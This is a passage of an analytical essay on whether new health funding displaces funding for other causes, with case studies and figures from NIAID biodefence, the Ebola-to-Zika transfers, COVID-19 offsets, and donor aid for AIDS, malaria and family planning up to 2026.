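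| 2000 | 33 | 1,744 | – | – |
| 2001 | 42 | 1,999 | 14.6% | 15.1% |
| 2002 | 187 | 2,153 | 7.7% | 11.4% |
| 2003 | 1,162 | 2,445 | 13.6% | 9.7% |
| 2004 | 1,600 | 2,542 | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| 2005 | 1,658 | 2,646 | 4.1% | 1.8% |
| 2006 (estimate) | 1,664 | 2,695 | 1.9% | 0.5% |

The 2003 figure for biodefence leaves out $371 million for buildings, so nearly all of the increase came in a single year.

NIAID was right that its non-biodefence research had grown, by 52% in the five years to 2005. But the whole NIH was growing quickly, and this research might have grown faster without biodefence. The other institutes are a rough control group, and their non-biodefence budgets grew by 50% over the same period. At that rate, NIAID's non-biodefence research would have received about $2,620 million in 2005, slightly less than the $2,646 million it actually received. The displacement rate within NIAID was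 therefore about 0.

This comparison can't show a loss that every institute shared. Growth in the NIH's non-biodefence budget dropped from 15.1% in 2001 to 1.8% in 2005, possibly because Congress had just given the NIH so much for biodefence. A simpler explanation is that Congress had just completed a planned doubling of the NIH budget. NIAID argued that the Bush administration had already decided to spend the money on biodefence, so if the NIH had not received it, the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security would have. That is plausible, but NIAID was defending its own budget, so its argument is not the best evidence of what the government would otherwise have done.

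The legal caps on federal spending lapsed in 2002, so Congress could pay for biodefence without cutting other spending that year. But the government was running a deficit, so future taxpayers bore much of the cost.

### Fewer grants, more money

The microbiologists had a better case after 2003, when the budget almost stopped growing. According to NIAID's figures, its non-biodefence research grants fell by 198 between 2003 and 2005, from 3,478 to an estimated 3,280, while its biodefence grants rose by 396, from 491 to 887. That is one fewer non-biodefence grant for every two biodefence grants added, or a displacement rate of 0.5 counted in grants.

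Spending on biodefence grants rose by $279 million over two years. Spending on other grants rose by $139 million, or about $0.50 for each additional dollar spent on biodefence grants. The number of other grants fell because each one cost more.

NIAID blamed inflation for the fall in the number of grants, but inflation explains only part of it. The average non-biodefence grant grew from about $426,000 to $495,000, or 16%, while consumer prices rose by about 6%. If grants had grown only as fast as consumer prices, the same money would have paid for nearly 3,600 of them, more than in 2003. Much of the fall therefore came from larger grants, which NIAID could have awarded with or without a biodefence programme. The cause would have made little difference to a young scientist whose application failed, which may be why Gross's description seems to conflict with NIAID's totals.

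The 41% fall reported in the letter is less reliable. The signatories compared the five years from 1996 to 2000 with a later period that was eight months shorter. Correcting for this reduces the fall to about 32%. They also counted grants from only four review panels, while the number of panels reviewing NIAID's applications on bacterial physiology grew from 21 to 30. Some grants could have been missed because a different panel had reviewed them.

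NIAID also defined biodefence broadly, which helped some related fields. It allowed biodefence money to fund research on *Salmonella* and *Shigella*, common causes of food poisoning. Between 2000 and 2004 its funding for research outside its own laboratories rose by 270% for *Salmonella* and 560% for *Shigella*, and NIAID attributed much of this to biodefence. Funding for tuberculosis research grew by 105%, but funding for malaria research grew by only 40%, less than the 48% growth in the NIH's overall non-biodefence budget. A harmless laboratory microbe would have been even harder to present as a potential weapon, so the signatories may well have been right about their own part of microbiology, even though funding for the field as a whole was growing.

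In one case, money clearly moved in the direction the letter's signatories feared. An anthrax vaccine was funded with $233 million taken from existing grants, equal to about a seventh of NIAID's biodefence spending in 2005. NIAID did not mention this in its reply to the letter.

The build-up lasted much longer than the panic. In 2006 Congress created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which takes promising drugs and vaccines through the expensive final stages of development, as the Congressional Research Service (2025) explains. By March 2026 its investments had led to 110 approvals, licences and clearances by the Food and Drug Administration. The NIH as a whole had $2.85 billion for medical countermeasures in 2025, nearly a quarter of a century after the letters. (Countermeasures are the drugs, vaccines and tests that a government would use against an attack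 or an epidemic.)

### Leftover Ebola money

Ebola reached the United States in the autumn of 2014, a few weeks before the midterm elections, and Congress approved about $5 billion to fight it. Because this was emergency funding, Congress did not have to offset it elsewhere in the budget. By early 2016 the epidemic in West Africa was nearly over and a lot of the money remained. The Obama administration had promised much of it to at least 30 other countries to help them detect and stop future epidemics, according to *White House to transfer $589M of Ebola funds to combat Zika virus* (Taylor, 2016).

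In February 2016 the administration asked Congress for $1.89 billion, all of it as emergency spending, to respond to Zika, a mosquito-borne virus that causes severe birth defects. Congressional Republicans suggested using the unspent Ebola money first. This was reasonable, since money already available could be spent on mosquito control sooner than money that required a new law. Some Republicans were also willing to replace the Ebola money later if officials needed it.

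In April 2016, with no new funding expected, the administration moved $589 million to the Zika response, including $510 million from Ebola funds. The Congressional Research Service's *Zika Response Funding* (2016) traces $80 million of the Ebola money to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was to spend it on Ebola anyway. The other $430 million was a loss for work on future outbreaks abroad.

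For most of 2016, Zika money came largely from other health programmes, especially those meant to prevent future epidemics. In August the administration redirected another $81 million to Zika, with $34 million coming from other NIH accounts and $47 million from agencies responsible for children and families, Medicare and Medicaid, and the treatment of addiction and mental illness. The CDC had also taken $44 million from grants that help states prepare for public health emergencies.

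Congress meanwhile considered several proposals to pay for the Zika response. The table gives the amounts in millions of dollars and the displacement rate each proposal would have had on paper.

| Version | For Zika | Money cancelled elsewhere | Displacement rate on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| House bill, May | 622 | 622 | 1 |
| Senate bill, May | 1,108 | 10 | 0.01 |
| Compromise, June | 1,108 | 760 | 0.69 |
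| Law, September | 1,108 | 0, or up to 400 | 0 to 0.36 |

The last row gives a range because the law classed all the Zika money as emergency spending and offset none of it, but another part of the same law cancelled $400 million of earlier funding. The Congressional Research Service could not tell to what extent those cancellations were related to Zika.

A cut may also cancel money that nobody was going to use. The June compromise would have cancelled $543 million that Congress had set aside to help American territories create health insurance exchanges, which no territory had chosen to do. Excluding that money reduces the compromise's displacement rate from 0.69 to about 0.2.

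The compromise failed in the Senate three times, and much of the controversy had little to do with the size of the budget. Members objected to restrictions that could have kept money from clinics affiliated with Planned Parenthood, and to the cancellation of funds from President Obama's health law. In late September, some senators held up the final bill because it offered no help with contaminated water in Flint, Michigan. Flint was a rival cause in a sense, but its supporters wanted aid added to the bill rather than taken from the Zika money, and Congress later agreed to address it in another bill.

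The September law restored the $44 million that the CDC had taken from state preparedness grants. It did not restore the Ebola money, and it cancelled another $117 million of what was left. Work on preventing future Ebola outbreaks lost several hundred million dollars to Zika. Counting only the $1.1 billion that Congress added misses this loss and makes the displacement rate look close to 0.

### From $400 billion to nothing

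The COVID-19 pandemic temporarily removed almost every limit on funding. Between March 2020 and October 2022, Congress gave the Department of Health and Human Services more than $400 billion for the domestic public health response, mostly as emergency money. This was about 60 times the department's 2025 funding for medical countermeasures, though much of it went to other needs, such as hospitals and testing. Congress granted the money for broad purposes and let the department move it between accounts. According to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 Supplemental Appropriations for the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS)* (2022), this flexibility sped up the response but made it hard for outsiders to trace which funds had paid for which activities.

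In March 2022 the Biden administration asked for another $22.5 billion for vaccines, treatments, tests, and research on vaccines that would work against many coronaviruses. Republicans insisted on offsets. Democratic leaders settled on $15.6 billion and agreed to pay for it out of earlier pandemic aid. About $7 billion was to come from taking back 2% of the recovery money for state and local governments, and the rest from other COVID-19 relief, according to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *It Should Be Easy to Offset Additional COVID Funds*.

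Many Democrats then discovered that their own states would lose money and refused to let the bill proceed. House Speaker Nancy Pelosi removed the $15.6 billion the same day. Fram (2022), in *House Democrats abandon COVID spending plans in hopes of clearing path*, called this a remarkable rebellion in which ordinary members defeated one of their leaders' top priorities.

The abandoned plan would have had a displacement rate of 1, but all the money would have come from other pandemic aid, not from schools, climate research or cancer patients. Congress clearly could spend more that year, and it did so on almost everything else. The same bill increased domestic spending by 6.7% to $730 billion, an increase of about $46 billion, or nearly three times the COVID-19 money.

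The war in Ukraine weakened Democratic leaders' bargaining position on COVID-19 funding, but it probably wasn't the reason the funding failed. Aid for Ukraine grew from $10 billion to $13.6 billion within days, in the same bill, and Democratic leaders could no longer hold up the bill while they looked for a better offset. Pelosi gave the urgency of helping Ukraine as a reason to proceed without the COVID-19 money. In April, senators from both parties agreed on $10 billion for COVID-19 in a separate bill, but that failed too, reportedly because several senators wanted votes on amendments first.

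The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget pointed out that Congress could instead have raised the same $7 billion by trimming a recent highway bill by about 1%, or $10 billion over ten years by extending cigarette taxes to vaping. But road builders and vaping companies would have fought these offsets as hard as the states fought for their recovery money. An offset gives a particular group a reason to oppose the new spending, whereas borrowing spreads the cost over people who mostly never notice it. A cause can therefore lose all its proposed funding in a fight over offsets even when Congress could spend much more.

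In June the administration moved $10 billion in COVID-19 funding intended for testing and other purposes to vaccines and treatments. In September Congress did not fund the administration's renewed request. In March 2024 Congress took back $4.3 billion in unspent COVID-19 money in a spending package that increased funding for BARDA by $65 million and for the national stockpile of emergency medicines by $15 million (Axios, 2024).

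### The budgets of 2025 and 2026

If the panic-and-neglect account is right, regular preparedness budgets should have shrunk after 2022. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), in the health department, runs four of the main programmes. BARDA funds late-stage research, Project BioShield buys new countermeasures, another programme prepares for pandemic influenza, and the Strategic National Stockpile stores supplies.

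The figures for 2023 and the first set for 2025 come from an industry group, the Alliance for Biosecurity, in its *FY2025 Appropriations Request* (2024) and *FY 2026 Appropriations Requests* (2025). The others come from ASPR's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* (2026), which moves salaries and central costs to a separate line. The year 2025 appears twice so that the figures within each half of the series are comparable. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

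| Programme | 2023 | 2025 | 2025, without central costs | 2026, without central costs | 2027, president's request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA research | 950 | 1,015 | 909 | 944 | 654 |
| Project BioShield | 820 | 825 | 825 | 850 | 725 |
| Pandemic influenza | 300 | 335 | 308 | 308 | 308 |
| Stockpile | 965 | 980 | 918 | 938 | 938 |
| Total | 3,035 | 3,155 | 2,960 | 3,040 | 2,625 |

Congress gave these programmes 4% more in 2025 than in 2023, which was less than inflation, and nearly 3% more in 2026. The emergency money had gone, but the regular programmes lost little, and their funding seems to have levelled off. NIAID's biodefence budget similarly stopped growing after 2004 but stayed close to its peak.

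A level budget can still fall further short as new products are developed. The stockpile is supposed to buy the countermeasures BARDA has developed and replace them as they expire, but its budget has not kept up, so each success in development adds to the competition for the stockpile's money. ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) warns that products without a commercial market may disappear, which would waste what the government spent on developing them.

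ASPR estimates that the government needs $66.9 billion for countermeasures between 2025 and 2029, and that funding will fall $33.5 billion short if it stays at the level the president proposed for 2026. It concedes that appropriations "have never been sufficient" to meet all the requirements. The estimate deserves some scepticism, because agencies calculated their own needs and deliberately ignored competing priorities. BARDA's funding alone would rise from $1.8 billion in 2026 to $13.7 billion in 2027, which Congress is unlikely to approve. CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* reports that Prashant Yadav, an expert on medical supplies at the Council on Foreign Relations, complained that ASPR's document contains no cohesive plan for emergencies. Even so, the shortfall has lasted through several outbreaks. In the previous edition, ASPR estimated that BARDA needed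 $29.5 billion more through 2027 than the 2023 budget would provide.

The president's budget request for 2027 would end the plateau by cutting ASPR's funding by $356 million, or nearly 10%. It would eliminate the Hospital Preparedness Program, which helps hospitals prepare for disasters, and the Medical Reserve Corps, a volunteer network. It would also remove the $10 million set aside for "Disease X", the usual name for a future epidemic caused by a pathogen not yet identified.

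Some of the cuts would free money for another kind of preparedness. The request includes an extra $325 million to run a reserve of the active ingredients in essential medicines, while cutting $290 million from BARDA's research and $277 million from hospital readiness. The reserve may be worth having, since medicine shortages are a danger in a pandemic, but it would compete for money mainly with other pandemic preparations.

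Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *House bill puts $48.8 billion toward biomedical research*, reports that in June 2026 the House Appropriations Committee gave more to BioShield and the stockpile but cut $237 million from hospital preparedness. It also cut the CDC's budget by $1 billion, to $8.1 billion, while adding $184 million for the agency's work on readiness and emerging threats. The CDC cuts affected HIV prevention, chronic disease prevention and a programme on climate and health, among other areas. This is the kind of displacement the microbiologists complained about in 2005, and it is much easier to document here because the total for health, education and labour was 3% lower than the year before.

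None of these cuts had become law when the Senate committee published its own bill in mid-November. The president had proposed eliminating the hospital programme for 2026 as well, but Congress kept it. Faust (2026), in *The President's 2027 Budget wants the destroy the CDC again*, expected Congress to reject the deepest cuts to the health department for a second year.

### Ebola and the Iran war

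The latest test of the system began in May 2026, when the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an outbreak of a rare species of Ebola virus with no approved vaccine or treatment. By 2 December it had caused 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 confirmed deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). It is the second-largest Ebola outbreak, after the West African epidemic of 2014 to 2016.

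In June 2026 the White House asked Congress for more than $1.4 billion for Ebola, an amount that Josh Michaud, an analyst at the health policy group KFF, thought was probably about right (MyJoyOnline, *Trump seeks more than $1.4bn in Ebola funding from Congress*). But the request was part of an $87.6 billion package that was mostly for the war with Iran. Patty Murray, the senior Democrat on the Senate Appropriations Committee, refused to "rubber-stamp" the war money (Navy Times, *White House asks Congress for $87.6 billion, mostly for Iran war*, 2026). In July the House narrowly adopted a $95 billion budget plan for the war and other White House priorities. Conservatives were wary because it did not offset the spending, and the Senate was sceptical (Associated Press, 2026).

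Attaching a small cause to a popular bill can help it get funded, but the war was unpopular in Congress, and Ebola made up less than 2% of the request. If the Ebola money was delayed as a result, it was because the White House put both in one request, not because the war needed Ebola's $1.4 billion. The House Appropriations Committee Democrats also pointed out that the request included money for global health security, which House Republicans were cutting in their regular bills. The emergency money would therefore have paid for some of the work that the ordinary budget was about to stop funding.

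The administration began spending on Ebola before Congress acted. By late September it had committed $886 million, including $107 million from the health department, according to MyJoyOnline's *US pledges $267m more to fight Ebola in central Africa*. Money was available partly because the administration had declined to spend some of the foreign aid Congress had approved, which had annoyed members of both parties. Other aid programmes lost money to Ebola only if the administration would otherwise have spent it on them.

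### Rival causes or fading attention?

Fading public attention explains most of the change in how Congress treated COVID-19 funding between 2020 and 2022. When the public was frightened, Congress borrowed hundreds of billions of dollars without requiring offsets. By 2022, new COVID-19 funding had to be offset, although the virus was still killing Americans and Congress was increasing spending on nearly everything else. Members also had little to gain at elections from funding preparedness, as Healy and Malhotra found.

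Ebola funding shows the same pattern. The $5 billion that Congress approved in 2014 was about $175,000 for each of the roughly 28,600 people infected in West Africa. The $886 million committed by September 2026 is about $71,000 for each case confirmed in Congo by early December. The comparison is crude, because the $5 billion also paid for preparations at home and in other countries, and the later response may still grow. Still, the higher figure dates from a year when Americans were afraid of catching Ebola and many of them were about to vote.

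Public attention doesn't fully explain when Congress funds a response, however. Zika was spreading and frightening people throughout the summer of 2016, yet Congress took seven months to pay for the response. Leftover Ebola money gave Republicans a good argument for delay, and disputes over abortion and health insurance also held up the funding. Leftover money was an obstacle again in 2022, when critics could point to billions of unspent dollars from earlier relief bills. A generous response to one emergency makes it harder to raise money for the next, at least until the old money runs out.

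When Congress or the administration needed to offset spending on one biological threat, it usually looked first at money for another, often money for preventing future threats. Ebola funds paid for much of the early Zika response, and COVID-19 relief funds were supposed to pay for COVID-19 vaccines. These sources were the easiest to defend because the money was unspent and already had a similar purpose. If governments treated AI the same way, an urgent programme against AI catastrophe would threaten other AI budgets, such as those for detecting fraud or testing systems for bias, well before it threatened funding for malaria or climate change.

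NIAID's other research avoided this for a few years because Congress gave the institute new money during a period of growth and without a legal cap. A cap makes competition between programmes matter much more, but Congress sets the cap. For 2027, the House committee allowed $189.3 billion for health, education, labour and related agencies, while the Senate committee allowed about $209.9 billion in its *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*. The difference is more than five times ASPR's budget, so the total the two chambers agree on will largely determine how much biodefence has to compete with hospital readiness and HIV prevention next year.

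## Whether AIDS funding displaced other health aid

AIDS campaigners faced the objection that their cause drew resources away from others long before people who warn about AI did. Annual funding to fight HIV/AIDS in low- and middle-income countries grew 28-fold between 1996 and 2005, to $8.3 billion. In *HIV/AIDS and the rest of the global health agenda* (2006), the political scientist Jeremy Shiffman welcomed the money but feared that it was crowding out help for people with other diseases. AIDS caused about 5% of deaths in these countries, yet its share of official aid for health and population programmes rose from 7.2% in 1998 to 23.8% in 2003. In the American aid budget, its share reached 43.1%, while the share for strengthening health systems fell from 20.2% to 1.1%.

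Shiffman cited the example of Rwanda, where about 3% of people had HIV. Three international programmes had allocated the country $187 million for AIDS since 2003. Spread over four years, that would be about $47 million a year, more than the $37 million a year the government spent on all health care.

Shiffman proposed a "Hippocratic Oath for health advocacy", under which AIDS campaigners would avoid harming other causes and make stronger health systems a central demand. He did not ask for less AIDS money.

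### A loss of $3 million or $2.7 billion

In *Has donor prioritization of HIV/AIDS displaced aid for other health issues?* (2008), Shiffman returned to the question with data up to 2005. The table gives donors' commitments in millions of constant dollars. Population programmes mainly pay for family planning.

| Aid for | 1992 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| HIV/AIDS | 213 | 2,614 |
| Population programmes | 890 | 887 |
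| All other health work | 1,671 | 7,606 |
| Total | 2,774 | 11,107 |

Funding for population programmes fell by only $3 million between 1992 and 2005, but if they had kept their 1992 share of the total, 32.1%, they would have received about $3,560 million in 2005, nearly $2.7 billion more than they did.

Neither comparison uses a believable counterfactual. The comparison of amounts assumes that aid for family planning would not have grown without AIDS, although aid for other health work more than quadrupled. The comparison of shares assumes that donors would have given the full $11.1 billion without any AIDS campaigning. It also attributes too much of the loss to AIDS. AIDS aid grew by only $2.4 billion, so to account for the $2.7 billion loss from population programmes, each added dollar would have had to displace more than $1.10 from those programmes alone. At least some of their lost share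 must have gone to other health work.

A better method is to ask what donors would have done with the $2.4 billion by which AIDS aid grew.

| Without the growth in AIDS aid, donors would have | Population programmes in 2005 | Their loss to AIDS | Loss per extra AIDS dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| given none of that money to health | $887 million | 0 | 0 |
| divided it among other health causes as they divided the rest in 2005 | $1,138 million | $251 million | $0.10 |
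| given all of it to population programmes | $3,288 million | $2,401 million | $1.00 |

In the middle row, the overall displacement rate is 1, but family planning bears only a tenth of the loss. Its share may have been larger, because AIDS and family planning programmes often need the same clinics and staff. The OECD, which keeps the official aid statistics, still counts HIV control under population and reproductive health. A project that hands out condoms could be recorded as either HIV control or family planning, so part of the stagnation in family planning funding may be relabelling. The Bush administration's refusal from 2001 to fund foreign family planning groups that promoted abortion also contributed. A loss of a few hundred million dollars therefore seems more plausible than either $3 million or $2.7 billion, but the aid records cannot confirm it.

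In its reply to Shiffman's article, the Center for Global Development, an American think tank, considered what might have happened without the AIDS funding. Other causes might have received the money, or their funding might have grown even less without the attention that the epidemic brought to health in poor countries. The reply also pointed out that general support for health systems grew by more dollars than any other category between 2003 and 2005. Shiffman's editorial had relied on figures that ended in 2003, when such support seemed to be stagnating. However, donors sometimes record several years of promises at once, which can make a single year look unusually generous.

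### Comparing countries instead of totals

In *Has HIV/AIDS displaced other health funding priorities?*, Lordan, Tang and Carmignani (2011) compared recipient countries to try to estimate more closely what other health aid would have been without AIDS funding. They tested whether a country that received more AIDS money then received less for malaria, tuberculosis, its general health system or other health work. They measured aid to 44 countries between 1991 and 2007 in dollars paid out, rather than in amounts promised or shares of aid.

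In simplified notation, their model is

$$\ln W_{jt} = a_1 \ln H_{jt} + a_2 \ln H_{j,t-1} + b_1 \ln H^{\text{other}}_{jt} + b_2 \ln H^{\text{other}}_{j,t-1} + c \ln W_{j,t-1} + \text{controls} + u_j + v_t$$

where $W_{jt}$ is the aid that country $j$ received in year $t$ for, say, malaria, $H_{jt}$ is its AIDS aid, and $H^{\text{other}}_{jt}$ is the AIDS aid that went to all other countries. The term with $c$ allows for donors' habit of repeating last year's grants. The term $u_j$ removes lasting differences between countries, and $v_t$ removes anything that affected every country in the same year.

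In the working-paper version of their study, Lordan and colleagues estimated that 1% more AIDS aid reduced a country's health-system aid by 0.09% in the same year. The loss per extra AIDS dollar depends on how much the country receives for each purpose. If it receives equal amounts for AIDS and for its health system, the health system loses about 9 cents. If it receives five times as much for its health system, the loss is about 44 cents.

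The malaria estimate is far larger, implying that 1% more AIDS aid in one year reduced malaria aid by almost 11% the next. Taken literally, this means a country whose AIDS aid doubled would have kept less than a thousandth of its malaria aid. Nothing like that happened during the great expansion of AIDS funding, so the estimate must be too large, even if its direction is right. In the 29 countries with the most malaria, the estimated reduction was 19% for each 1% more AIDS aid. Lordan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the neediest countries lose most, but it could equally be a sign that something is wrong with the model.

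Both findings were significant only at the 5% level, and the main test contained 16 estimates of displacement, so about one would be expected to reach that level by chance. Neither effect was significant in countries where no more than 1% of adults had HIV, and Lordan and colleagues concluded that displacement disappears there. The data were probably too noisy to tell, because the estimate for those countries was still a fall in malaria aid of nearly 5% for each 1% rise in AIDS aid.

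The study found no displacement of tuberculosis aid, and suggested that this was because donors treat the two diseases as complements, since people with HIV are much more likely to develop active tuberculosis. This explanation makes medical sense, but it implies that tuberculosis aid should have risen with AIDS aid, and the regression showed no significant increase.

The larger limitation is that the model cannot be used to answer Shiffman's question about the total. If AIDS campaigns led donors to cut malaria aid by a fifth in every country, the term $v_t$ would absorb the whole cut and the regression would show no displacement. If donors instead moved malaria money from Zambia to Mali because Zambia was already receiving so much for AIDS, the regression would show displacement even though world spending on malaria had not changed. Lordan and colleagues acknowledge that they measure a country's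 loss relative to other recipients. Their results are reasonable evidence that donors sometimes offset AIDS money within a country, but not that AIDS campaigners reduced world spending on malaria.

### COVID-19 and the growth of the total

Total health aid kept growing for years after this debate. Aid from governments, foundations and development banks more than tripled in the first decade of the century, then rose slowly until 2019, according to *Financing Global Health 2025* (2025), a report by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington. In 2021, as donors paid for COVID-19 vaccines and treatment, health aid reached a record $80.3 billion.

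Most of the pandemic money seems to have come on top of what donors would have spent on health anyway. *Global Health's Evolution and Search for Identity* puts health aid in 2021 at almost $46 billion without COVID-19 funding, so the pandemic accounted for roughly $34 billion. If donors had taken all of that from other health programmes, those programmes would have received about $80 billion without the pandemic, which is hardly credible after a decade of slow growth. A loss of a few billion dollars is quite possible.

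The money did not all come from other kinds of aid either. OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near-term* (2026) reports that health spending during the pandemic raised total official development assistance (ODA), or government aid to poorer countries, by 15% between 2019 and 2021. Aid to Ukraine then grew from $1 billion in 2021 to $18.6 billion in 2023 and helped raise the total by another 20%.

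Although total aid grew, direct aid from donor governments to the least developed countries fell by 12% between 2021 and 2024, and direct aid to sub-Saharan Africa fell by 7.2%. International organisations made up for some of this by increasing their grants and cheap loans to the same countries by 11.3% and 23.4%. Some donors said they were moving money to these organisations, so at most part of the fall came from donors diverting aid to Ukraine.

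### Was the Pandemic Fund's money new?

In 2022 governments set up the Pandemic Fund at the World Bank to help poorer countries detect and contain outbreaks. A list of contributions can't show whether they added to total aid, because that depends on each donor's budget rules. If a government fixes its aid as a share of national income and counts its contribution as aid, £20 million for the Fund means £20 million less for other aid. If a legislature adds the money to its existing aid budget, the contribution doesn't reduce other aid that year. Donors face the same choice with climate money that they count as aid.

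A contribution can also be new to the Fund without increasing total funding for preparedness. If a donor gives the Fund $50 million and withdraws $80 million from disease laboratories in Africa, total funding falls by $30 million. This risk grew once donors started cutting aid. Outside money, including aid, pays for almost 80% of pandemic preparedness and response in low-income countries, according to the OECD's *Latest 2026 ODA projections reveal aid for health is further at risk* (2026). Yet the OECD expects health aid to fall by 46.6% in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and by 53.5% in Uganda between 2024 and 2026. Both countries had Ebola outbreaks in 2026.

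### Britain pays for defence out of aid

Total aid began to shrink in 2024. In 2025, aid from the main donor governments fell by 23.1% to $174.3 billion, the largest fall on record, according to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026). The United States cut its aid by 56.9%, which accounted for three-quarters of the decline. The OECD expects a further fall of 6.9% in 2026.

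Britain offers the clearest case of one cause losing money to another. In February 2025 its government announced that it would cut aid from 0.5% of national income to 0.3% by 2027 and spend the money on defence. IHME reports that ministers cited threats to national security and that military spending rose to its highest level since the Cold War. Because the government moved the money directly from aid to defence, the displacement rate was about 1 by design. With AIDS and family planning, researchers have to estimate what the displaced cause would otherwise have received, but here the announcement gave both the old aid target and the new one.

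Think Global Health's *The State of Global Health Funding* (2026), which presents IHME's October estimates, reports that Britain cut its health aid by 37%, or $891 million, in 2026. This one-year cut was the largest by any donor that year and almost as deep as the two-fifths reduction planned for British aid as a whole.

AIDS and malaria campaigners argued for two decades over which was taking the other's money, and then both lost funding to military spending. A government that needs to offset new spending may cut a large budget whose beneficiaries don't vote in its elections, rather than a similar programme. If so, the causes most like the new one are not always the most likely to lose funding. American lawmakers looking for Zika money in 2016 did turn first to Ebola funds, but those were unspent and easy to take.

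Donors also chose to cut aid when they could have afforded to maintain it. The OECD calculates that aid would have risen by 1.4% in 2026 if donors had kept giving the same share of national income as in 2025. Britain could have raised taxes or borrowed to pay for its forces, so its aid budget was fixed only because the government decided to treat it as fixed.

### Did the causes fall together?

If AIDS funding had displaced other health aid, that aid should have recovered when AIDS funding fell. KFF's *Donor Government Funding for HIV in Low- and Middle-Income Countries in 2025* found that governments gave $6.2 billion for HIV that year, down from $8.3 billion and the lowest amount since 2007. The table compares this with IHME's estimate for all health aid and the OECD's figures for other official aid.

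| Kind of aid | Change in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Humanitarian aid | −36% |
| Development projects and technical help | −26% |
| HIV, from donor governments | −25% |
| All official aid | −23% |
| Hosting refugees in donor countries | −22% |
| All health aid, including foundations and development banks | −12% |

Funding for HIV and other aid fell together. HIV programmes lost $2.1 billion, and that money was not redirected to food aid or water projects. A November 2025 IHME analysis found that HIV/AIDS programmes had lost the greatest proportion of their funding, according to Think Global Health's *One Year Post-USAID, Global Health Funding Stuck in Limbo*. The analysis also found widespread losses for tuberculosis treatment, water and food aid in the Middle East and Asia.

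Aid for AIDS and other health causes fell together mainly because they shared a donor, so the joint fall is weaker evidence against displacement than it looks. The whole fall in HIV aid came from the United States, while other governments' contributions stayed flat. When a donor cuts nearly everything, the cuts don't show how it would have divided the money if it had kept giving. Even if AIDS had taken money from malaria while the American budget was growing, malaria would have gained nothing when that budget collapsed.

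Donors other than the United States halved their HIV funding between 2011 and 2025, from $3.2 billion to $1.6 billion, while health aid as a whole mostly grew or held steady until the recent cuts. Those donors were therefore shifting from AIDS to other priorities well before 2025. The American share of government HIV funding rose from 59% to 74%, which left a cause that critics thought too powerful largely dependent on one government.

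The OECD's projections for individual diseases can't settle whether funding for different causes falls together, because the OECD mostly assumed that each donor would keep dividing its aid as it did in 2024. It expects aid between 2024 and 2026 to fall by up to 59.6% for malaria, 57.2% for tuberculosis and 54.1% for reproductive health and HIV, but by only 22.2% for education. The projected fall is larger for malaria than for education because malaria's donors are cutting their aid more, not because anyone has observed them choosing education over malaria.

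Estimates of the fall in total health aid also vary widely. The OECD projects a drop of 29% to 46% over 2025 and 2026, while IHME's latest figures show a fall of 12% in 2025 and 5% in 2026, or about 16% in total. The OECD's range covers governments' direct aid. IHME also counts development banks and private foundations, some of which increased their giving in 2026, the Gates Foundation by $249 million and regional development banks by $270 million. In July 2025, IHME had first estimated a 21% fall for that year.

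Much of the development banks' new money seems to be for health systems, which Shiffman thought AIDS was depriving of money. Health systems may therefore gain funding relative to AIDS, even though few donors have moved money from one to the other.

Funding for some causes will keep falling together because they share an institution. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which began work in 2002, provides nearly two-thirds of international money for tuberculosis, more than half for malaria and over a quarter for HIV, according to Human Rights Watch's *Donor nation cuts to global health financing affect millions* (2026). During the expansion, alarm about AIDS could bring in money for malaria through the Fund. Shiffman's editorial missed this benefit because it treated the Fund as a source of AIDS money. Now a donor that loses interest in AIDS and gives less to the Fund also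 reduces the money for tuberculosis. By February 2026 donors had pledged $11.85 billion of the Fund's $18 billion target for 2026 to 2028.

### Competition for a shrinking total

A shrinking total does not by itself make competition zero-sum. Suppose a donor gives $50 million each to AIDS and malaria, then cuts its budget from $100 million to $80 million. If each cause gets $40 million, neither has displaced funding for the other. If campaigners keep AIDS funding at $50 million, malaria gets $30 million, which is $10 million less than under an even cut. Each dollar that AIDS receives above $40 million is a dollar less for malaria, so the displacement rate is 1 even though AIDS funding never rose.

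The extra $10 million for AIDS comes from malaria programs because the donor's budget is fixed at $80 million, not because it fell. Had the budget been fixed at $120 million, the money would still have come from malaria programs, but they would have expanded more slowly instead of having to close clinics. People are likely to fight harder over closures than over slower growth, which may be why competition feels more zero-sum in bad years even when budgets are just as fixed in good ones.

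Campaigners can also defend AIDS funding without taking money from other health programmes. Think Global Health's *The State of Global Health Funding* (2025) reports that PEPFAR, the American AIDS programme, survived an attempt in Congress in July 2025 to cancel part of its budget. Congress kept approving steady HIV funding, but the administration did not spend all of it. If campaigners persuaded officials to release the unspent money, HIV programmes would gain funding without reducing what malaria programmes receive. This would not work in Britain, where the government has lowered the limit on total aid spending.

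Donors also control only part of the money spent on HIV. According to The Straits Times' *World risks HIV resurgence as funding falls 18%, UNAIDS says* (2026), international HIV funding fell by 18% in 2025 by the United Nations' count, but total HIV funding fell by only 6% because the affected countries spent more of their own money. Across Africa, 49 of 54 countries have raised their health spending. In poor countries, the extra money may come from schools or roads. By mid-January 2026, the United States had signed agreements with 15 African governments that require them to spend more on health in return for American aid, so some of the displacement may now be happening in their budgets, which aid statistics do not cover.

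## Climate funding and the promise of new and additional money

AIDS campaigners won their money without any promise that other health aid would be protected, but climate negotiators got such a promise in writing. Since 1992, rich countries have agreed several times that climate money for poorer countries should be "new and additional", so that a dollar for a sea wall does not mean a dollar less for a school. Additionality is whether money for a new purpose comes on top of what donors would have spent anyway. If donors had kept the promise, the displacement rate would be 0.

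### A promise with no starting point

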